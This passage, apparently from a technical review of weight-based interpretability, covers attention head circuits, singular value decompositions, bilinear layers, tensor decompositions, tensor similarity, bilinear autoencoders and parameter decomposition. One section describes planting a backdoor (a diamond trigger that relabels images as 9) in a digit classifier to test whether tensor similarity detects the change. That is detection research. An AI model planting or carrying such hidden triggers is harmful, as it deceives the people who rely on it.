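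2. A softmax turns token i's scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. The head averages the values W_Vxⱼ using these weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to token i's vector.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) groups the four matrices into two products, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_OW_V. The head adds the sum over j of AᵢⱼW_OVxⱼ to token i's vector. W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Both are d-by-d matrices, but their rank is at most the length of the head's short vectors. In GPT-2 small, they are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64.

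Only the products affect the model. If R is any invertible 64-by-64 matrix, replacing W_Q with RᵀW_Q and W_K with R⁻¹W_K changes the queries and keys. But W_QᵀRR⁻¹W_K is still W_QᵀW_K, so every score stays the same. Replacing W_O with W_OR and W_V with R⁻¹W_V likewise leaves W_OV unchanged. A single entry of a query or value vector therefore has no fixed meaning. (Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. They have a different W_QK for each distance between tokens, and R must commute with the rotations.)

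Splitting a head into W_QK and W_OV also explains some odd predictions. In a model with one layer of attention heads and no neurons, W_QK sets how strongly "in" and "at" attend to an earlier "keep", and W_OV sets which next words "keep" makes more likely. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

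### Singular values and eigenvalues

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along a reading direction vₖ, multiplies it by the *singular value* σₖ, and outputs the result along a writing direction uₖ. The reading directions are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the writing directions. The singular values are positive, and their number equals the rank of M.

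For example, let M have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are √45 ≈ 6.7 and √5 ≈ 2.2. The larger piece reads along (1, 1)/√2 and writes along (1, 3)/√10, and the smaller reads along (1, −1)/√2 and writes along (3, −1)/√10. The larger piece alone is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The squared differences between its entries and those of M add up to 5, the square of the smaller singular value. The *Eckart–Young theorem* implies that no other matrix of rank one is closer to M and, in general, that the r largest pieces give the closest matrix of rank r. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) notes that an array with more than two indices, unlike a matrix, may have no best approximation with a given number of pieces.

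The singular values of a head's W_OV matrix measure how strongly the head transmits information, but not whether it writes back what it read. For example, the identity matrix copies its input and the negative identity flips its sign. Both have singular values of 1, but the eigenvalues are 1 for the identity and −1 for its negative. A 2×2 matrix that only reads (1, 0) and writes it as (0, 1) has a singular value of 1, but both its eigenvalues are 0 because it writes nothing along the direction it reads. The eigenvalues of W_OV also stay the same under any change of coordinates in the residual stream, while its singular values depend on the choice of inner product.

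Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test whether heads copy tokens. They multiplied W_OV by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives a table of how much each attended token raises the score of every next token. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head dimension. Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end doesn't change the product's non-zero eigenvalues, so the table's non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a much smaller matrix.

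A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests copying. Some heads in other models attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, so they may be deleting information from the residual stream.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues show copying only on average.

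### Composition between heads

Heads in different layers can work together because a later head can use an earlier head's output. The best-known example is the *induction head*, which continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier as the tokens "D" and "ursley", an induction head at a new "D" attends to the earlier "ursley" and predicts that "ursley" will come next. A head in an earlier layer makes this possible by copying information about each token to the token after it. The induction head uses this information to compute its keys, so the key at "ursley" matches the query at the new "D".

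Elhage and colleagues measured such connections from the weights. If h₁ is the earlier head and h₂ the later one, the score for composition through the keys is

‖W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖)

where ‖M‖ is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. For queries, the transpose of W_QK replaces W_QK, and for values, W_OV(h₂) does. The researchers subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, because even unrelated heads overlap a little.

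If the directions of one matrix are random relative to those of the other, the average squared score is 1/d, which gives a typical baseline score of about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Two heads with 64 equal singular values and exactly matching subspaces would score only 1/√64 = 0.125. If they shared just one of their 64 directions exactly, the score would rise from 0.036 to about 0.039. A score for whole matrices can therefore easily fail to reveal a connection between two heads that uses only a few directions.

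The first published scores were wrong because the software moved the first factor of a product to the end, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, suppose A reads from the direction (0, 1) and writes to (1, 0), while B reads from and writes to (1, 0). Then AB is zero, but BA has norm 1. The corrected scores confirmed the connection between the induction heads and the head that copies from the previous token. They also showed that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

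### From token lists to masks

Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed in 2022 that the singular vectors of a model's weights might be interpretable. Multiplying a writing direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens often formed recognisable groups, except those for the direction with the largest singular value. In a comment on their post, Davis Brown reported the same exception in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top direction tended to encode something like fur, a texture common to many classes.

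In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues extended this to connections between heads. They found that heads in different layers pass information through a few singular directions. Scores computed from whole matrices can miss connections that use so few directions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for three tasks. One was *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model should continue "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". The others were choosing the right pronoun for a name and predicting a number larger than the one given in the prompt. Ahmad et al. decomposed W_QK, W_OV and both neuron matrices in every layer into singular directions, and trained a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1, for each direction. Training rewarded masks that kept the model's predictions the same and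 penalised large mask values. In W_OV and the neuron matrices, a masked direction carried information from a slightly altered prompt instead of being set to zero, which kept the activations realistic.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.77 |
| pronouns | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.86 |
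| greater than | 95% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |

KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, with 0 meaning no difference. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of removing over 95 per cent of directions as minimal. That is fair for the pronoun task but doubtful for the number task, where exact match is 0.33. Several numbers can be correct in that task, so the masked model may still give valid answers, but the table has no accuracy figure to confirm this.

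In head 9.6, which matters for indirect object identification (IOI), one direction gave names an average value of 3.5 and action words −4.4. Another responded to names, usually more strongly at the first mention; for example, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. A third responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. In the pronoun task, changing the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she" reversed every prediction. This is stronger evidence than the token patterns because it shows an effect on behaviour.

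The masks also gave much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. But a mask trained on a different basis might be equally sparse, so the result doesn't show that singular vectors are the best directions to use. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions.

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply the same idea to the neuron layers of GPT-2 models rather than to attention heads. They call each rank-one piece a detector–effector unit, because it detects an input pattern and writes a corresponding output. They report that the method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than training an auxiliary model such as an SAE. However, unlike a head's W_OV, a neuron layer has a non-linear function between its two matrices.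 This function acts on each neuron separately, so a singular direction of the first matrix, which passes through many neurons, doesn't emerge as a single direction.

### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) address the missing justification in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They added an attention head to the toy autoencoder that produced the polygons, using 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, with one of its singular vectors pointing along the query feature and the other along the key feature.

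They prove a more general result for this task. Let X be the matrix of query feature directions and x₁ the chosen feature. The trained W_QK has rank one, and its query-side singular vector is proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

The key side has the same form. So in general the singular vector is a probe direction rather than a feature direction, although the two point the same way in a tight frame. For the earlier features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives (1, −0.75) as the first feature's interference-free probe, which has a cosine of 0.8 with that feature.

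Franco and colleagues tested how much uneven features would matter in practice by estimating the unevenness in GPT-2 from SAE directions and imposing similar amounts on the toy model. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by XXᵀ, which undoes the inverse in the formula, improved the match considerably.

The match also held for 20 pairs of features in 50 dimensions. Singular vectors are orthogonal and features needn't be, but training moved the features that the toy model's head used until they were orthogonal too. A real model has less freedom to do this. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 pairs of singular vectors each, and the vectors from all the heads can't be mutually orthogonal in 768 dimensions.

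Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match between features and singular vectors. The SVD splits the score between a query token r and a key token s into a sum of terms, σₖ⟨r, uₖ⟩⟨vₖ, s⟩. If a head attends because of one or two features, and these lie along singular vectors, a few terms should make up most of the sum. They looked for this pattern in the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others, since a softmax depends only on differences between scores.

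In Pythia-160M, the heads involved in IOI had no such sparsity early in training but developed it later. By the end of training, one to four terms were usually enough to reach the full score difference, and the number was similarly small for most heads in GPT-2. This count can be misleading because terms can cancel. If the terms are 3, 3 and −5, one of them already exceeds the total of 1. But a separate measure of sparsity gave the same result, and the sparsity disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. This is good evidence that the singular basis is special for these heads, although some showed much less sparsity.

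### Inputs, ties and overlapping features

In Pythia, the largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, because a term also depends on how far the tokens extend along the two singular vectors. For example, a singular value of 1 with components of 10 on both sides contributes 100, while a singular value of 10 with components of 1 contributes only 10. The Eckart–Young theorem weights errors in all matrix entries equally, which amounts to assuming that inputs vary equally in every direction. Discarding small singular values is therefore risky if the goal is to explain what a head does on real text.

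Weighting the decomposition by the data fixes this. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. The SVD of MC^(1/2) then gives the approximation to M, of a given rank, with the smallest average squared error in its outputs. Suppose the inputs to the two-by-two matrix M vary 100 times as much along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), measured by variance. The piece with the smaller singular value then produces 500 of every 545 units of squared output, so a rank-one approximation should keep that piece. W_QK needs a weight on both the query side and the key side. However, the weighted decomposition depends on the chosen text and may drop directions that matter only for rare inputs.

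*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) compared singular directions with the vectors that Gemma-2-2B's matrices output on Wikipedia text. It split each matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed the blocks separately. For the attention output matrix of layer 6, a direction from a block captured on average 35 per cent of the squared length of the output vectors, against 10 per cent for a direction from the whole matrix. The comparison favours blocks because of how the average is taken. With the default settings, each method supplies eight directions. Those from the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares sum to at most 100 per cent and can't average more than 12.5 per cent. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same output can be counted several times. The result shows that the blocks find directions the model uses heavily, but not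 that these directions together explain more of the output than those from the whole matrix.

Data weighting helps less when singular values are equal or nearly equal. If two pieces have the same singular value, rotating their two left singular vectors and their two right singular vectors by the same angle gives another valid SVD. Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but when two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can turn their vectors a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its singular vectors along the axes, and changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by about 32 degrees. In a larger matrix, the plane spanned by two such vectors hardly moves if the other singular values are well separated from these two, so it is safer to interpret the plane than either vector. In the experiment with 20 pairs of features, the head had to respond to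 each pair with a different strength, which kept the singular values apart.

A head can also respond to more features than its rank. Franco and colleagues found that most singular vectors in the toy model still matched features, while the less important features shared singular vectors. The match can fail completely if the features are equally important. Suppose a head matches red to red, green to green and blue to blue, using the three directions at 120 degrees. Its W_QK is the sum of their outer products, which is 1.5 times the identity. The head works, since matching colours score 1.5 and different colours score −0.75. But the two singular values are tied, so any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors. Weighting by data would break the tie if some colours were more common, but would still give two directions for three colours. Recovering all three requires a decomposition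 that allows more pieces than the rank.

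## What do tensor decompositions add for bilinear layers?

A *tensor* is an array that may have three or more indices. Unlike a singular value decomposition, a tensor decomposition can be unique even when it has more pieces than dimensions. A tensor can also exactly describe a bilinear layer, which is one kind of neuron layer, so researchers can study such a layer from its weights alone.

### A layer made of products

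A *bilinear layer* multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry:

g(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product, W and V turn the input x into two lists of hidden values, and P turns their product into the output. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed studying these layers because linear operations and a third-order tensor describe them completely, although they are non-linear in their input.

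To see why, choose an output direction u. Hidden unit h contributes a multiple cₕ of ⟨wₕ, x⟩⟨vₕ, x⟩ to the output along u, so the total is

xᵀQx, where Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

An expression of this kind is a *quadratic form*. The entries Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so replacing each with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the form's value. Stacking the symmetric matrices for all output coordinates gives the layer's third-order tensor, which has one output index and two input indices.

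A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λₖ and mutually orthogonal unit eigenvectors qₖ, so the output along u is a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁⟨q₁, x⟩² + λ₂⟨q₂, x⟩² + …

For example, the function x₁x₂ has the matrix with rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The formula then gives

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

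If x₁ and x₂ are features with values 0 or 1, this product is their AND. When only one feature is active, the two squares are equal and cancel. When both are active, the second square is zero and the first is 4/4 = 1.

A sum of squares has the same value at x and −x, so a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for an input and its negative. Adding a constant entry of 1 to the input removes this restriction, because the products then include linear and constant terms.

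### Reading circuits from eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used these eigenvectors to interpret trained networks, developing a method from the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). They first trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits. Each digit has its own output direction, so finding the eigenvectors requires no images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the leading positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke and the bottom curve. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

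The eigenvectors also exposed overfitting. In classifiers trained without added noise, they emphasised stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns near the edge that caused misclassifications, which shows that the eigenvectors affect the classifier's behaviour.

One test with a known answer was a puzzle in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The weights of a bilinear network trained on this task had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because the square of an image's dot product with the picture is large for both the picture and its negative.

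Meaningful output directions are harder to find in a language model, so Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one SAE feature activates on words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the product x₁x₂. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding a negation feature strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. Approximating the feature with these two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with its actual activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

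They chose this circuit because it was clear, but low rank was not limited to it. In models with up to 335 million parameters, predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the SAE features on inputs where those features were active. This result depends heavily on the SAE. When they trained an SAE 16 times as long, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Because SAEs are trained on activations, the analysis of language models also depends partly on data.

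### Decomposing the whole tensor

Eigenvectors describe one output direction at a time. If no output directions are known in advance, we can decompose the whole tensor instead.

The *Tucker decomposition* writes a tensor as a smaller *core* tensor and one matrix of directions for each index. For example, a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor has about 134 million entries, while a 20 × 20 × 20 core and its three matrices together have about 39,000. Rotating one matrix and reversing the rotation in the core leaves the tensor unchanged, so a Tucker decomposition identifies subspaces rather than individual directions. The *higher-order SVD* chooses specific directions by flattening the tensor into a matrix along each index in turn and taking the singular vectors. Pearce and colleagues used only the flattening that combines the two input indices, which gives a set of output directions with a quadratic form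 for each. In the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5.

The *canonical polyadic* (CP) decomposition expresses a tensor as a sum of R rank-one pieces. For a tensor with three indices, each piece is the outer product of three vectors, so its entries are products of their coordinates. The smallest R for which the sum equals the tensor exactly is the tensor's *rank*. A bilinear layer's weights already have this form, with one piece per hidden unit, made from that unit's output vector and two input vectors.

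Unlike a factorisation of a matrix, a CP decomposition is often unique. The *k-rank* of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. For three indices, *Kruskal's condition* is that the three k-ranks, one for each index, add up to at least 2R + 2, where R is the number of pieces. If it holds, the pieces are unique up to order and scale. Tarasov and colleagues state the condition for any number of indices. For a matrix, it would require two k-ranks to add up to at least 2R + 1, which is impossible because neither can exceed R.

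Suppose a layer squares its input's component along each of four directions that point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and writes the results along four linearly independent output directions. Any three of the input directions are independent, so the k-ranks are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, the minimum required for R = 4. The tensor therefore determines all four directions, even though they lie in only three dimensions. The sum of their outer products doesn't, because it is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector. The three colour directions at 120 degrees don't satisfy the condition, since 2 + 2 + 3 is less than 8. Their decomposition is in fact not unique, because three squares along almost any other directions in the plane can produce the same outputs.

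With 4,096 dimensions for each index, Kruskal's condition can guarantee a unique decomposition into at most 6,143 pieces, which is more than an SVD allows but far fewer than the number of nearly orthogonal directions. The story model has 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units per layer, but the condition can guarantee uniqueness for only 767 pieces. Its layers may still have unique decompositions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

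Finding the pieces is a separate problem. Tarasov and colleagues note that computing a tensor's rank is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works for every tensor. Numerical fitting doesn't settle the question either, as the cubic polynomial 3x²y shows. It equals the limit of

n(x + y/n)³ − nx³

as n grows. Two cubes can therefore approximate it as closely as we like, but matching it exactly takes three. A fitting algorithm that allows two pieces keeps improving while the pieces grow without limit and nearly cancel. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, by contrast, are easy to compute.

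### Attention and deep networks

An ordinary attention head is not a polynomial because of its softmax. Without the softmax, a head multiplies a score, which is quadratic in the token vectors, by a value, which is linear in them, so its output has degree 3. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *bilinear attention*, which multiplies two such scores and a value, so the output has degree 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

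Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. Two layers of bilinear attention have degree 25, and three bilinear neuron layers have degree 8. The single tensor for three such layers with 128 inputs and a constant would have 129⁸, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, entries per output. We never need to write it out, because the small tensors of the separate layers determine it. Together they form a *tensor network*, a set of tensors joined by sums over the indices they share. This description is exact only if every part of the model is polynomial, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also replaced the usual normalisation steps with a single rescaling before the output, based on the first token.

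### When two networks compute the same function

A direct comparison of weights can miss that two networks compute the same function. For example, one hidden unit may compute x₁ times x₂ and another x₂ times x₁. The first unit's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the second's has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their entry-by-entry inner product is 0. Symmetrisation makes the two matrices equal. In general, symmetric tensors correspond one to one with polynomials, so two tensors define the same polynomial exactly when their symmetrised versions agree.

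Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define *tensor similarity* as the cosine between two networks' symmetrised tensors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this similarity is 1 exactly when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, so the networks compute the same function up to scale.

Their preferred version of the inner product is the *Gaussian metric*, the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. It can be computed from the weights without sampling any inputs. For quadratic forms with symmetric matrices Q and S, the average is

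2 tr(QS) + tr(Q) tr(S)

where tr is the trace. The functions x₁² and x₂² have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a Gaussian similarity of 1/3, because neither output is ever negative.

For deep networks, an algorithm computes the inner product one layer at a time without building the full tensor. Because it symmetrises each layer separately, networks that compute the same function can score below 1, though a similarity of 1 still means that the functions match up to scale. For example, suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both return x₁²x₂² on every input, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0.

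The clearest experiment involved a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers trained a one-layer network to recognise house-number digits, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10 per cent of the images and those images labelled 9. The backdoor then worked on 96 per cent of attempts, while accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average between checkpoints on opposite sides.

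| Method | Difference |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity showed the change more clearly than the two other methods that didn't require knowing the trigger, and it identified the affected digit. But it detects changes between checkpoints, so it needs an earlier version of the network and can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless change.

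They also studied *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises. A one-layer network learned to add numbers modulo 113, and its checkpoints formed three groups, corresponding to initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. The similarities showed that the network kept reorganising after its validation accuracy became perfect. They also compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed several distinct stages of training, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. They judged this from plots, and it isn't clear which changes in the model's abilities the stages correspond to.

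Real inputs are not independent normal variables. In a toy task, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10, so much of the network didn't affect the answer. Language model activations might cause a similar problem, since text produces activations in only some regions of the space.

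### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

The same algebra can describe the activations of an ordinary network. A *bilinear autoencoder* gives each latent i a symmetric matrix Mᵢ and the value

zᵢ = hᵀMᵢh

where h is the activation vector. It then uses the latents to reconstruct the table of products hhᵀ rather than h itself. For 1,024 dimensions this table has about a million entries, but the training loss can be computed from the latents and their inner products without building it.

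A single quadratic latent can represent a circle that a linear dictionary would often tile with many latents. The latent ⟨q₁, h⟩² + ⟨q₂, h⟩² has the same value at every point of a circle around the origin in the plane of q₁ and q₂. That value doesn't give the position on the circle, but projecting h onto the eigenvectors q₁ and q₂ does.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used the autoencoder's weights and groups of interacting latents to find three-dimensional subspaces of Qwen3-0.6B's activations. In one subspace, the first digits of years formed a circle. They inspected about 50 candidates and found non-linear structure in roughly half.

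*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of latent for Qwen3.5-0.8B. "Atomic" latents use a single hidden unit, "composite" latents combine a few, and "quadratic" latents can combine any number. Composite latents reconstructed activations better than atomic ones, and quadratic latents did better still. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents. One covered references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens that make up "U.S.", and another placed uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A linear dictionary could cover the same points with several latents but would not show that those latents belong together.

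Bilinear autoencoders also had a lower error than a TopK SAE in most layers. This comparison favours them, because it measures error on hhᵀ, which they train on and the SAE doesn't. They also have no hard limit on how many latents can be active, while the SAE could use only 32 at a time. Dooms and colleagues prove that a squared reading ⟨w, h⟩² exceeds a fixed threshold far more rarely than the plain reading ⟨w, h⟩ does, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ for unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions at a threshold of 1/2. This supports quadratic latents less than it seems to, because the squared reading exceeds 1/2 only when the plain one is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the plain reading's threshold is raised to 0.71, the squared reading exceeds its own threshold of 1/2 twice as often as the plain one exceeds 0.71.

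Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties shared only 15 to 50 per cent of their individual latents, but the subspaces they captured agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found similarly reproducible subspaces with ordinary SAEs. Dooms and colleagues did not test whether changing these latents changes the model's behaviour, so it remains unknown whether the model uses the shapes they found.

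### The cost of exactness

An exact tensor description requires a bilinear architecture, and deployed language models rarely have one. Many use *SwiGLU*, which applies the smooth function Swish(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to one of the two factors before multiplying. Pearce and colleagues compared the alternatives in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. (ReGLU applies a ReLU to one factor.)

| Training limit | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
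|---|---|---|---|
| same data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| same time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The bilinear model's loss was slightly higher for the same amount of data, but the difference almost vanished for the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also cite larger experiments by Noam Shazeer, in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. Using bilinear layers therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, though these comparisons don't cover models as large as those companies now deploy, and the models tested still use softmax in attention.

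Fine-tuning can also convert an existing model to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues gradually replaced Swish with a linear function in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a model fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model performs similarly, but fine-tuning may have changed its mechanisms, so a circuit found in it may not exist in the original.

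Another option is to keep the weights unchanged and approximate each neuron by a polynomial. For small t, Swish(t) is about t/2 + t²/4, so a SwiGLU unit is approximately half a bilinear unit plus a cubic term. For a ReLU whose input t is a standard normal variable, the best quadratic approximation is about 0.2 + 0.5t + 0.2t², which explains 97 per cent of the output's variance. However, it is inaccurate for unusual inputs: at t = −5 it gives 2.7 instead of 0. The approximation is also much worse for rarely active neurons. If a bias shifts the threshold to two standard deviations, the neuron is active on about 2 per cent of inputs, and the best quadratic explains only about 35 per cent of the variance. Low-degree polynomials are therefore least accurate for the sparsely active neurons that the ReLU constructions for superposition depend on.

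## Can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Tensor decompositions describe a layer exactly only if the layer computes a polynomial. *Parameter decomposition* works on ordinary networks because it chooses pieces of the weights by testing how the network's output changes without them. It aims to write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged. Each piece or group of pieces is then a candidate *mechanism*, a part of the network that does one job.

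### More pieces than the rank

Suppose a layer has three ReLU neurons, one for each of the three colour directions at 120 degrees: r = (1, 0), g = (−1/2, √3/2) and b = (−1/2, −√3/2). The rows of its weight matrix W are r, g and b. On a pure red input, the neurons receive 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and output (1, 0, 0). The layer performs three tasks, detecting red, green and blue, but W has only two columns, so its rank is 2.

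The SVD of W has two pieces with equal singular values, so we can take the coordinate axes as the reading directions. Red then needs only the piece that reads along (1, 0). Green needs both pieces to produce (0, 1, 0). For green, the first piece alone gives (0, 0.25, 0.25), and the second alone gives (0, 0.75, 0).

Writing e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the axes of the three neurons, we can also split W into three pieces:

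W = e₁rᵀ + e₂gᵀ + e₃bᵀ

When the input is red, the second and third pieces only push their neurons below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. We can remove or halve one or both without changing the output, so each colour needs only one piece.

| | SVD | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | the rank | can exceed the rank |
| Directions | mutually orthogonal | any |
| Few pieces give | the closest matrix | the right output on one input |
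| Depends on | the weights | the weights, the data and the later layers |
| Unique | if the singular values differ | no general theorem |

The weights alone don't determine the three pieces. Since r + g + b = 0, adding the same vector w to e₁, e₂ and e₃ gives different pieces with the same sum. But the red piece alone must turn red into (1, 0, 0), so the first entry of w must be zero. The same argument for green and blue makes the other two entries zero, so with these reading directions, only the original pieces fit the layer's behaviour.

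### Attribution and random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), in 2025. Each component has as many entries as the network has weights. Training makes the components sum to the original weights, keeps their rank low, and uses only those with the largest estimated effects on the current inputs. Shi and colleagues report that APD recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some that used superposition or spanned several layers. However, one of its test cases was the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, whose solution was later found to rely on a quirk of the set-up.

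APD also needs a lot of memory. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published later in 2025, instead uses rank-one *subcomponents*, each confined to one matrix. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

SPD removes subcomponents instead of computing attributions. A trained function assigns each subcomponent an *importance* between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and training keeps the output close to the original. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore always unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire,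 compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it.

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They first decomposed a two-layer model trained on a task that requires an induction head. One subcomponent was enough for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The decomposition matched the model's outputs with fewer pieces than a truncated SVD needed. But its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original model's, so matching the outputs did not guarantee matching the internal steps.

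They then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Two subcomponents in the first neuron layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete in the original model made his correct sport much less likely and barely affected the prediction for the other athlete. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

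This is causal evidence that the directions matter for those facts. But with only two sentences, most of the weights go unused, and training can build a new circuit from them instead of finding the original one. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing random subsets of layers during training, so that no subcomponent could rely on the others being present.

### Four demands and a harsher test

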